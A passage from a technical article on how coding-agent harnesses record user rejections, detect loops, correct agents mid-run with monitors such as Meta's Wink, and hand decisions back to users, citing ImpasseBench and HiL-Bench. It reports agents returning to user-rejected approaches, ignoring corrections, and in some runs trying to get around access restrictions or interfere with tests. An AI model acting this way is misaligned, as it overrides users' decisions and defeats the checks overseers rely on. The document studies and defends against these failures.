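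SWE-Trail stores these attempts and uses them to identify when extra effort is worthwhile in a new run. For example, if earlier runs failed after the agent edited the code and then kept reading without testing the edit, the system checks for the same pattern in new runs. When it finds the pattern, the agent proposes several next actions, and the system briefly tries two of them and continues with the one with better evidence. SWE-Trail doesn't exclude approaches for having failed before.

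Li and colleagues never show the agent the stored history, because they collect runs to train other models, which won't have that history when they are used. The harness can supply a rejection record in every session, so this reason for withholding it doesn't apply.

Showing agents lessons from past failures has had mixed results. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, collected procedures that experts had written after failed attempts to prove programs correct. They asked two models to write specifications for 31 programs in a language where familiar symbols had new meanings. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 19 programs with the expert procedures and 15 with generic advice of the same length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 16 with the procedures and 18 with the generic advice. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The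 task is also very different from ordinary debugging, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that stored lessons help.

Failed attempts can be useful to record, but they should go in a separate field from the user's rejections, so that a program doesn't enforce them as if the user had forbidden them. The agent may still have good reason to retry a failed approach, such as the lock.

### When a rejection is out of date

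Teams often leave instruction files alone after writing them. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since their first commit. An unchanged file can still be correct, but in another study they cite, a checker found that 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

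Outdated rejections are harder to detect than outdated references. A program can check whether a function still exists, but not whether the company still pays for its test servers by the minute. If the user rejected the pause because of that cost, a later reader would know to reconsider it only from the "Reason" and "Ask again if" fields.

Xu and Wu's remedy for outdated files could bring a rejected approach back. They added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report the conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. But the record forbids waiting, and if other tests in the web shop already pause for five seconds, an agent that applies the sentence literally could add another pause. Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions of the code, which an agent can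 check, from rules, which it should follow, but their sentence does not. Anyone who uses it with a rejection record should therefore add that the user's rejections take precedence over existing code. Xu and Wu did not test such an exception.

An expiry date should prompt a review rather than cancel the rejection automatically, because only the user can reopen it. A user study of Zoro suggests that reviews are worthwhile. In the study, 12 developers completed two tasks each and reused 56 rules in the second task. The agent had misapplied 13 of those rules in the first task, but after the developers revised them, it applied 12 of the 13 correctly. The study didn't compare the revised rules with unrevised ones, and the second task was different, so some of the 13 might have worked anyway.

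When the user reverses a decision, the change belongs in the original entry. If someone adds it at the bottom of a long log, an agent may find the old decision and miss the new one, as happened with the architectural verdict described earlier. If the user had allowed waiting at step 17 of the intermittent test session, the top of the entry would change to this:

```text
R-001  Waiting longer for the invoice              Status: reopened

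Reopened       By the user, 14 September 2026, step 17, for this test:
               "all right, let it wait for the invoice"
```

The harness must then switch off any check attached to the entry, or it will go on blocking what the user has just allowed.

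## Detecting a loop and correcting the agent mid-run

A rejection record covers only the approaches someone has written down. Several harnesses also include a *loop detector*, a rule or model that checks the agent's trajectory and flags a loop, whether or not the user has rejected anything. An alert can lead to a *course correction*, a message or action from the harness meant to move the agent off an unproductive path. Most loop detectors look for repeated commands or text, so they would miss the retry helper in the intermittent test session, which repeats an approach in new code.

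### Counting repeated calls

The simplest detectors count identical tool calls in a row. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation of a Python library for building agents, describes a detector that raises an alert after three consecutive reads of the same file. It also raises an alert when two calls alternate, such as a search, a file read, the same search and the same file read.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, compares the results as well. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, an agent is stuck in any of these situations:

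- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action ends in an error at least three times.
- The agent writes at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles.
- The agent keeps running into errors about the size of its context.

The detector is on by default and can stop the run. It treats two actions as the same only if the tool, the content and the model's accompanying thought all match, so it may miss an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time. It also examines only what happened after the user's latest message. This makes sense for loops, since a new message often changes the task, but it means the detector can't compare a new edit with the attempt the user has just rejected. In the intermittent test session, the latest message is the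 rejection at step 5, so the detector no longer looks at the pause from step 4.

OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a count of repeated tool calls that is harder to reset. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many providers, and its development kit adds one to the count whenever the model repeats a call after seeing its result. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the count, but a change in the inputs does. The detector is off by default. OpenRouter says the detector misses some repetition, including calls that contain a new timestamp each time and text that rephrases the same idea. Developers can solve the timestamp problem by choosing which inputs to compare.

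Other rules look for repetition within a window of tool calls. *Loop detection*, from the documentation of OpenClaw, another agent program, describes a guard that checks the next few tool calls after the harness shortens an overfull conversation. If the same tool, inputs and result recur often enough in that window, OpenClaw ends the run, because shortening the conversation evidently didn't break the loop. This guard is on by default, but OpenClaw's general loop detection is not.

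Google's Gemini CLI detects loops by counting repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, according to its published code (Google, 2025). According to comments in the code of Koda, a coding agent that copies Gemini CLI's method, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection. That is hard to check for Claude Code. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents but leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it only as a compiled program.

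A rule about repeated calls can wrongly flag an agent that is checking a fix for the intermittent test. The test fails about once in twenty runs, so one pass is weak evidence that a fix works. If the fix does nothing, the probability of n passes in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. An agent that ran the test 59 times in separate calls would be doing careful work, but a limit of three or four identical calls would flag it. The agent can avoid this by repeating the test within a single command.

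*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* uses a more careful rule, which counts a repeated test as wasteful only if the agent hasn't changed the code since the last run. The rule would still count rerunning an intermittent test as wasteful. In 1,200 benchmark runs without a user, wasteful repeats occurred in 49.67% to 83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, but accounted for at most 5.39% of the cost. An alert for every repeat would therefore interrupt about half the tasks or more for a modest saving.

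### Search loops and reverted edits

A detector can also look for patterns in what the agent reads and edits. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on 2,500 runs, covering the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with each of five combinations of harness and model: Claude Code and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, Codex and OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with GLM-5. The runs had no user, so the study measures loops and similar patterns, not returns to rejected approaches. Their tool, TraceProbe, analyzes finished runs, but a harness could apply many of the same rules while an agent is working.

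TraceProbe reports a *search loop* when an agent makes at least ten searches or file reads in a row without writing to a file or running a command that checks the code. It reports *tool oscillation* when an agent reads a file, writes to it and reads it again at least twice, and each write either fails or is undone by a later write.

| Pattern | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
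|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 49.5% | 67.6% |
| Tool oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.8% |

Both patterns are more common in failed runs, but also on harder tasks, where agents fail more often anyway. The difficulty groups are based on how long a human would need for the fix (under 15 minutes, up to an hour, or longer). Shu and colleagues report how many runs in each group succeeded, so it is possible to estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty. If search loops were equally common in resolved and failed runs within each group (34.2% of both for easy tasks, for example), they would still appear in 43.5% of all resolved runs and 49.8% of all failed runs, because the failed runs include more hard tasks. That difference accounts for 6.3 points of the 15-point gap. For tool oscillation, the same calculation accounts for 1.8 of the 3.8 points.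 Difficulty may also explain some of the rest, because each group covers a wide range of tasks.

The search loop rule would be a bad reason to stop a run, since reading ten files before editing anything is often sensible. The rule matches about 746 of the 1,815 resolved runs and 384 of the 685 failed ones, so two of every three stops would end a run that was going to succeed.

When Shu and colleagues applied the same rules unchanged to 1,330 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, search loops were still more common in failed runs, but tool oscillation was now more common in resolved ones. How often agents reread files also varied with the harness. On those tasks, Claude Code and OpenCode had similar success rates with the same model, but agents read a file three times within ten actions, without editing it, in 16.9% of Claude Code's runs and 43.6% of OpenCode's. A team that wants to use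 such a rule should set the threshold using runs from its own agent.

There is often time for a correction. Shu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful runs on the same tasks to find where each failed run first diverged in its choice of functions. The median divergence came around 20 steps before the failed run ended. But a harness can't make this comparison during a run, because it has no successful run of a task that is still unsolved.

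### Asking a model to judge the run

A language model can recognise repetition that a counting rule misses, but each check costs money and takes time. Gemini CLI uses a model as a second layer behind its counting rule. One pull request moves the model's first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthens the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. It also adds the user's request to the model's input and tells the model not to count similar work across several files as a loop. Checking later and less often saves money, but many sessions, including the intermittent test session, end before the first check at turn 40.

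Meta's *Wink* describes a system that starts earlier. At a fixed interval (five steps in one experiment), the harness sends the trajectory to a second model while the agent keeps working. The second model looks for misbehavior and classifies any it finds. After each agent action, the harness checks whether the verdict is ready. If the second model found a problem, the harness adds guidance to the conversation inside "system-reminder" tags. The agent reads the guidance before its next step, but the user doesn't see it.

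In one of Meta's examples, a developer asked the agent to use a review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent began collecting the changes and reading the code without the tool. Wink prompted it to call the requested tool with the requested setting, and it did. This case is more relevant to rejected approaches than most examples of loop detection because the agent had broken an instruction rather than entered a loop.

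A harness can also compare each proposed edit with the rejection record. This check has to finish before the edit takes effect, so the agent must wait for it:

```python
def before_edit(edit, record, judge):
    for entry in record:
        if entry.status != "rejected":
            continue
        if judge(entry, edit.diff, edit.path) == "match":
            return Hold(entry.user_words, entry.instead)
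    return Allow()
```

The model behind `judge` reads the diff rather than the agent's description of it, and also judges whether the change falls within the rejection's scope. Comparing file names could miss a violation, since the agent might put the retry helper in a shared file that the invoice test imports. If the record has no active rejections, the harness makes no model calls and the check adds almost no overhead. None of the loop detectors above compares diffs with rejected approaches, and the error rate of this check is unknown.

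The next table applies each type of detector to the intermittent test session. It assumes that the agent makes all its edits in the test file, rereads the file before each edit and removes a failed fix before trying another. It also assumes that the agent checks each fix with one command that runs the test 100 times, and runs no other shell commands between these checks.

| Detector | What it finds | Result |
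|---|---|---|
| Four identical actions and results in a row | Reads and edits separate the test commands | No alert |
| Two alternating calls | Every edit is different | No alert |
| The same call three times, with other tools allowed in between | The test command after steps 4, 9 and 14 | Alert after step 14 |
| Tool oscillation | The agent wrote and then removed the pause and the lock | Alert at step 14 |
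| Similar lines in earlier code | Steps 4 and 19 have no line in common | No alert |
| Model that checks every five steps | The last check comes after step 15 | No alert before the agent finishes |
| Model that starts at turn 40 | The session has ended | No alert |
| Comparison with the record before each edit | The entry covers repeated checks | Alert at step 19, if the model judges correctly |

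The line comparison divides the number of lines two scripts share by the number of distinct lines across both, a measure taken from the cost study. In that study, scripts that score 0.60 or more count as near-duplicates. Step 4 has two lines and step 19 has nine, with none in common, so their score is 0/11 = 0 and a lower threshold wouldn't help.

Two detectors raise an alert at or just after step 14, but neither detects a return to a rejected approach. They would raise the same alert if the agent were about to find the race. The timing could still be useful because, under the ranking hypothesis, a return becomes more likely once the better alternatives have failed. A harness could use the alert to repeat the user's rejection or to ask the agent to report what it has tried.

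### How well Wink worked

Meta tested Wink in a VS Code extension that thousands of its developers use. Before measuring the effect of corrections, its researchers ran model-based classifiers on 42,807 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary work. They found loops in 5.21% of the trajectories, failures to follow instructions in 15.95%, tool call failures in 14.02% and unrequested changes in 6.62%. At least one of these problems occurred in 29.2%. A return to a rejected approach would count as a failure to follow instructions, because that category includes ignored constraints and ignored feedback, but the researchers didn't count such returns separately.

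Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 3.59% of trajectories and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.18%, but Opus failed to follow instructions less often, in 13.19% compared with 18.69%. Developers may have chosen the two models for different work, which may explain part of these differences. Still, the results show why a low loop rate is poor evidence that an agent respects rejections.

The researchers then collected 10,554 trajectories in which Wink had corrected the agent. A model read the 15 steps after each correction and counted the agent as recovered if it had stopped the flagged behavior and was clearly making progress.

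| Type of problem | Recovered, trajectories with one correction | Recovered, trajectories with several corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems, mainly loops | 94.29% | 73.78% |
| Tool call failures | 91.63% | 87.92% |
| Departures from the user's instructions | 87.83% | 78.52% |
| All | 90.93% | 79.07% |

The 90.93% probably overstates how often a first correction works. If it fails, Wink is likely to correct the agent again, which moves the trajectory to the right-hand column and leaves mostly successes in the left. Across both columns, the rate is 84.9%. Meta's researchers also checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and found a precision of 85.71%. If that holds for the whole left-hand column, about 4,048 of the 4,723 reported recoveries were real, or 78% of the 5,194 trajectories. The judge may have missed other recoveries, because it was told to count unclear cases as failures.

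Some agents would also have recovered on their own. *Wink* mentions cases in which the agent had already recovered by the time a delayed correction reached it, and a recovery rate without a control group can't show how often this happened.

Fifteen steps are also too few to rule out that the agent will return to a rejected approach. In the intermittent test session, the agent went back to the rejected approach fourteen steps after the user objected. If it had tried one more alternative first, the same judge would probably have counted it as recovered.

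Two comparisons with control groups give a better idea of the benefit. In the first, Wink monitored one group of runs without intervening and corrected the agents in another. It flagged 18.61% of checks in the uncorrected group and 15.14% in the corrected group, a relative reduction of about 19%. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated all checks as independent even though many came from the same run.

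The second was a 15-day A/B test in which Meta turned Wink on for half of its live traffic and off for the other half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Execution time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant but small. They are averages over all sessions, including those that never needed a correction, so the effect on a corrected session could be larger. The test didn't measure whether the finished code was better, and it covered only one company.

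Fewer interventions are not always better. After being corrected for ignoring instructions, agents sometimes ended their turn and asked the user how to continue, and Wink's developers consider these extra turns a drawback. But a user who has rejected an approach would probably rather answer a question than find that approach in the code again.

### Why rare problems cause many false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 runs, 5% of which contain a loop. It catches 80% of the looping runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It raises 50 × 0.8 = 40 true alerts and 950 × 0.02 = 19 false ones, so about a third of its alerts are wrong even though it flags few normal runs. The next table keeps these error rates and changes the other numbers.

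| What the detector reads | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs, half with a loop | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 1,000 runs, 5% with a loop | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 1,000 runs, 2.18% with a loop | 17 | 20 | 47% |
| 1,000 sessions, 10 with a return | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Only the 200 sessions in which the user rejected an approach, the same 10 with a return | 8 | 4 | 68% |

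The top row shows that a detector that is right 98% of the time on a balanced test set could be wrong in more than half its alerts in daily use. The third row uses the loop rate that Meta measured for Sonnet 4.5, and the last two use the invented session counts from the earlier discussion of return rates. Checking only sessions with a recorded rejection removes most of the false alarms without missing more returns, which is another reason to keep a record.

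More checks also produce more false alerts. A 50-step run is checked ten times if the harness checks every five steps. If each check had a 2% error rate and the errors were independent, about 18% of the normal runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would get at least one false alert. That is 174 of the 950 runs, compared with 19 with a single check. The harness could wait for two alerts in a row before acting, but this delays the correction by five steps, and a model that wrongly flags a run once may well do so again.

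### Choosing a response

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. With the same 40 true and 19 false alerts, stopping every flagged run saves 40 × 17 = 680 steps if ending a loop saves 17 steps, the median number left in the repetitive runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. But if each of the 19 normal runs has to redo 60 steps of work, the stops add 1,140 steps. A message that works in only half the loops saves 340 steps and may add one step to each normal run. With these numbers, the message is the better choice, although stopping the run is more reliable.

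Products often begin with a mild response for this reason. OpenClaw first logs warnings, then suppresses the repeated calls, and finally blocks the next round of tool calls. According to Koda, Gemini CLI tells the model to take a step back after the first detection and stops the run after the second. OpenRouter lets developers set a separate threshold for each response.

When the agent may be returning to a rejected approach, the harness should instead hold the edit at the first alert and then check whether the alert is right, because the user has already decided against the approach and waiting does little harm. If the alert is wrong, a short explanation from the agent or an answer from the user is enough to release the edit.

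### Messages and advice

Wink gives the agent instructions about what to do and what to avoid, usually including one to reflect and take another path. Meta's researchers also read a sample of trajectories in which the agent hadn't recovered. The most common reason was that the agent ignored the correction, which happened in 37% of them. In another 22%, it ended the task too early.

A general message such as "take a step back" may help an agent that keeps reading the same file. It's less suitable for a rejected approach, because the agent may step back, consider its options and again conclude that waiting is best. The message should say what the user ruled out, which alternatives have failed and what the agent may do now:

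```text
This edit waits longer for the invoice. The user ruled that out at step 5:
"do not fix this by waiting longer, find the race".
The lock and the separate test data did not fix the test.
Make the read depend on the worker's write, or stop and report to the user.
```

Better evidence supports advice that agents receive before they start. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* tested seven principles that its researchers wrote after studying wasteful runs. One is to break out of unproductive loops. Others are to form a hypothesis before searching, to reuse what the agent has already read, and to repeat a test only if the code has changed or there is new evidence. The researchers put all seven in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and tested them on 300 new tasks with four combinations of agent and model.

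The researchers analyzed the results separately for two benchmarks, which gives eight settings. In six of them, the principles reduced costs by 7.88% to 41.73%, more than the usual variation between runs. The share of solved tasks hardly changed, apart from one drop of 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also had models write advice based on the models' own wasteful runs. This produced 23 to 41 detailed rules per combination, on problems such as failed text replacements and shell quoting. These rules clearly reduced costs in only three settings, by 8.86% to 22.32%.

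The study suggests that a few general principles work better against waste than a long list of special cases. It doesn't show how much the principle about loops contributed, because the agents always received all seven. It also doesn't test messages sent during a run. Results for individual behaviors varied widely. For example, needless test repeats fell by 38.57% in one setting and rose by 45.68% in another. Most settings with the principles had only one run.

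The study's runs had no user to reject an approach. A general principle of respecting the user's decisions doesn't specify what those decisions were.

### Rollbacks, fresh sessions and other models

A rollback restores an earlier state of the files, the conversation or both. According to Rombaut, after each tool call Cline saves the state of the files in a separate Git repository, so developers can go back to any of these states without affecting the project's own history. Codex CLI can undo changes and roll back the conversation.

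In the intermittent test session, restoring the files to their state before step 19 would remove the retry helper, but the helper's code and the agent's arguments for it would stay in the context. Rolling the conversation back to just before step 19 would remove those too, while keeping the rejection and the two failures. The harness could then add the message above.

Going back further causes new problems. If the conversation ended at step 5, it would no longer include the failures of the lock and the separate test data. In the ranking illustration, the agent would try both again and then return to waiting. If the conversation ended at step 4, the rejection would be gone too. Rolling back files also can't undo changes outside the project. It would not have restored the accounts that the agent deleted with the Cognito user pool.

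A fresh session may restore some of the model's effectiveness, as restarts did in Adnan and Kuhn's debugging tests. But the harness has to supply the rejection record, including the list of failed attempts, when the session starts.

Switching models may help because another model may prefer different solutions. OpenRouter's development kit can tell the model that it is in a loop, run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back. The developer can limit how often this happens in a conversation. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, two agents built for benchmark tasks, can instead use a different model for each new attempt. Rombaut compared the agents' code but did not measure how well they solve tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether switching works. A stronger model may also choose waiting, as the first model did, because it is a common fix for such tests.

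OpenRouter warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call, so blocking only the repeated call isn't always enough. Stopping the run prevents further damage, but someone still has to decide what happens next. After OpenRouter's detector stops a run, the user can continue it by sending a new message. The detector keeps its counts, so it can stop the agent again if the repetition resumes.

Some harnesses limit the number of repair attempts. Reichmann, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Three the Magic Number?* that most earlier work on repair loops used fixed and often arbitrary limits. In the intermittent test session, a limit of two attempts after the user's objection would stop the agent after the separate test data failed, just before it returned to the rejected approach. A limit of three would allow the retry helper. But the limit of two would also stop an agent whose third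 idea was to wait for the worker's signal, unless the harness gave the user the option to let it continue.

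## Handing the decision back to the user

Once a harness has stopped an agent from returning to a rejected approach, only the user can decide whether to allow it. *Escalation* means the agent stops and asks the user for a decision or help. A harness can offer escalation as a tool that the model can call, like the tools for editing files and running commands.

### When the agent should ask

The clearest case for handing the decision back is when every permitted alternative has failed. An alternative counts as failed only if the agent has tried it and can show the result, or has found a concrete obstacle to it. In the intermittent test session, the lock and the separate test data had failed by step 14, but the agent had not checked whether the worker could send a signal after writing the invoice. It should read the worker's code before asking the user, because this takes little time and may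 make the question unnecessary.

Suppose the agent finds that the worker sends no such signal, and that adding one means changing code that also runs in the live shop. This is permitted, but the agent may think it riskier than letting one test wait. It should ask here too, because the user may be willing to change the worker. It should also ask in the conflict described earlier, where the user has restricted it to the test files as well, because the agent can't tell from the code which instruction the user would rather give up.

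The agent may be right that waiting is the only workable fix, but it should still ask the user to reopen that approach before using it. Its confidence is a poor guide because, under the ranking hypothesis, the agent might favor waiting even if a better fix existed.

### How ImpasseBench tests whether agents stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026) is the largest study of whether stuck agents stop. It introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark built from 102 bug-fixing tasks in ten Python repositories. The researchers injected twelve faults, one at a time, into the agents' environments.

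| Situation | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs outside help | Read-only disk; full disk; unreadable source files; write-protected source files; missing package; early loss of the execution environment | Check for a way to recover, then report what help it needs |
| The agent can edit but not test | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; loss of the environment after an edit | Save the edit and state that it is untested |
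| The error is temporary | A Git command that fails once; an environment that fails twice | Try again |
| There is nothing to repair | The bug is already gone | Check this and report it |

Eight model configurations attempted the tasks with and without a tool for escalating to a human. They also attempted versions of the tasks that had no fault. This produced 19,371 usable runs of up to 80 steps each. Even without the tool, an agent could end a run honestly by submitting its work and marking it as unverified.

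To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, the researchers marked the step at which it had seen enough evidence of the fault. For each fault, they wrote a card listing the required evidence, hidden from the agent, and a program compared the agent's commands and their output with the card. For write-protected files, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. For a lasting loss of the environment, the card requires three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of the fault produces the same error twice before it clears. The mark gives a consistent point from which to count further effort, though it doesn't prove that a repair is impossible.

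On the six faults that need outside help, agents without the escalation tool collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% of the runs continued until they exhausted their budget. The researchers then compared 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both with and without the tool. In both groups, the evidence was complete after about 7.5 steps on average. With the tool, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5.

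Some agents also tried to get around access restrictions or interfere with the tests. In these pairs, every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. The share of runs with an attempt fell from 3.89% to 0.68% when agents had the tool. The researchers introduced the tool together with instructions on when to use it to escalate, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

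### Differences between models and premature handoffs

The next table covers only the faults that need outside help. A ticket is the report an agent files when it uses the escalation tool.

| Model | Runs stopped at a limit, without the tool | Runs stopped at a limit, with the tool | Runs ending in a ticket | Tickets with enough information to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
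| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |

Coding ability doesn't explain these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.6% of the tasks without faults but often ran out of steps when it was stuck. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43.1% and almost never ran out, because it usually submitted its work as unverified. It therefore also seldom asked for help, even when it had a tool for that.

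An agent that asks the user at the first error can give up work it could have finished. When the environment failed only twice and then recovered, agents escalated in ten of 816 runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the error first appeared when the agent used its editing tool, and the run ended without a patch. The same two models continued in 14 other runs where the error first appeared this way. All 14 produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests.

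The researchers added a monitor to the harness for Qwen3-Coder 30B. When a refused edit, the file's ownership and a failed permission change all concerned the same file, the monitor listed all three facts in one reminder and offered a partly completed ticket. In a test on 102 different tasks with five of the faults, the share of runs in which the agent escalated rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each escalation, a script removed the fault and the agent continued. The share of runs that solved the task rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the gain came from write-protected files, where the number of solved tasks rose from 2 to 43.

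The monitor's effect on ordinary work is less certain. On tasks without faults, the model solved 50.3% in the original harness and 49.0% in the harness with the monitor. This result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance for showing that the monitor did no harm. The monitor sent no reminders in any of those runs, so the small difference is probably due to chance.

### What carries over to rejected approaches

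The faults in ImpasseBench are in the environment. No user took part in the runs or rejected an approach, so the study measured how long stuck agents continue, not how often they return to rejected approaches. Its most useful finding for rejections is that an agent can have all the evidence it needs to stop and still continue. The tool's effect also supports the idea that agents ask more readily if the harness makes asking an acceptable way to end a run, as when the weight of asking rose in the ranking illustration.

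A write-protected file blocks the agent's edit, but nothing in the environment blocks an approach the user has rejected. In the intermittent test session, for example, the agent could write the retry helper, and the test passed. The most similar fault is a missing package, because an agent can sometimes write code that doesn't need it. Agents with the escalation tool filed a ticket in only 2 of 264 runs with that fault. This was often reasonable, since in the experiment with the monitor, Qwen3-Coder 30B solved nearly half of the missing-package tasks without asking anyone. But an agent that works around a user's rejection in the same way has returned to the rejected approach. An escalation tool may therefore be much less effective against such returns than it was against locked files, unless the harness also holds edits that match the rejection record.

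It is also harder to define when there is enough evidence to escalate after a user rejects an approach. A program can recognise a refused permission change, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has run out of good alternatives. A harness could use a rough rule: wait until the record contains an active rejection and at least two failed alternatives, then offer to escalate if the next edit matches the rejected approach. This rule would miss an agent that returns to the approach after one failure, so the harness has to check edits against the rejection from the start.

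### Asking about missing and contradictory requirements

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested a situation closer to a rejection, in which the agent needs a decision that only a person can supply. They removed or obscured requirements in 300 software and database tasks, leaving three to five gaps in each. In 22% of the gaps, two requirements contradicted each other, as when one gave administrators a special privilege and another denied it. The agent could ask a simulated human for help, but it answered only questions about the gaps. The simulated human never objects to the agent's approach, so the benchmark measures only unmet requirements.

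On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69.1% within three attempts when it had all the information, but on only 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. Each of the four models tested asked about fewer than half of the gaps in these tasks. The drop in solved tasks exaggerates how often a model fails to ask any single question, because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), if the chances were independent.

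Trinh and colleagues score questions by precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two as follows:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. The same score could be used to judge requests to reopen a rejected approach. An agent that asked after every failed test would eventually ask at the right moment, but by then the user would have stopped reading its requests.

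Agents can't ask every useful question at the start. When Opus 4.6 could read the descriptions of the database tasks but couldn't inspect the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the text. This suggests that an agent should look for conflicts between the user's instructions before it begins work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents question a simulated client before they start building, which would be a good time to find such conflicts. But questions asked at the start can't settle whether to reopen a rejected approach after the alternatives have failed.

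Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. These results make it more plausible that rewarding only finished work discourages questions, but Trinh and colleagues didn't test whether agents that ask better questions return to rejected approaches less often.

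### What to put in the request

Agents in ImpasseBench often left out details of their own work that the user would need. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of the tickets from *Knowing When to Stop* and judged that 74.1% gave enough information to act on. Nearly all described the fault and the help needed in full, but 35.7% described the agent's progress only partly. These tickets might omit, for instance, which edits the agent had saved or tested. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own tickets highest. It didn't know which model had written each ticket, but it may still have favored its own style, and the researchers did not compare its ratings with human ratings.

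A request about a rejected approach needs the same information about progress, along with the user's original words. For the intermittent test, the agent could write this after step 14, once it has read the worker's code:

```text
DECISION NEEDED: how to fix the intermittent invoice test

Ruled out    At step 5 you wrote: "do not fix this by waiting longer,
             find the race".

I tried putting a lock around the database access (step 9) and using separate test data (step 14), but the test still failed after each change. I have removed both, so the test is as it was when we started.

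Evidence     In the failing runs, the test reads the invoice before the
             worker writes it. The worker sends no signal when it is done.

The user has three options. Option A adds a signal to the worker and makes the test wait for it, which fixes the order but changes code in the live shop. Option B lets this test check for the invoice for up to five seconds. It leaves the worker unchanged, but the user would have to reconsider their decision on waiting, and the test fails if the worker takes longer. Option C leaves the test as it is.

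I suggest A, because it does what you asked for at step 5.

Please reply A, B or C. Until then I will not change the worker
or add a wait.
```

The letters matter because a user might otherwise reply "ok" to a message with two proposals. Claude Code has a tool for asking such questions. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, the agent pauses to confirm which workflow the user prefers and offers a set of options.

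The request must also describe the permitted option fairly. If the agent had left out option A and written that waiting was the only way left, the user might have agreed on a false premise. An agent inclined towards the rejected approach could easily make this mistake, so the request should include what the agent found in the worker's code, not only its conclusion. If the user agrees to a wait, the harness should record that waiting is allowed for this test only. If the user refuses again, the harness should record that too, so that the agent doesn't repeat the question an hour later.

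### The cost of asking too early or too late

Questions take up the user's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. On a bug fix, an agent that asked for approval three times, before the lock, the separate test data and the signal, could take up 30 to 45 minutes of the user's time. A single question after the failures would take up 10 to 15 minutes. That question may not add an interruption, because a user who notices the agent returning to a rejected approach has to stop and object anyway.

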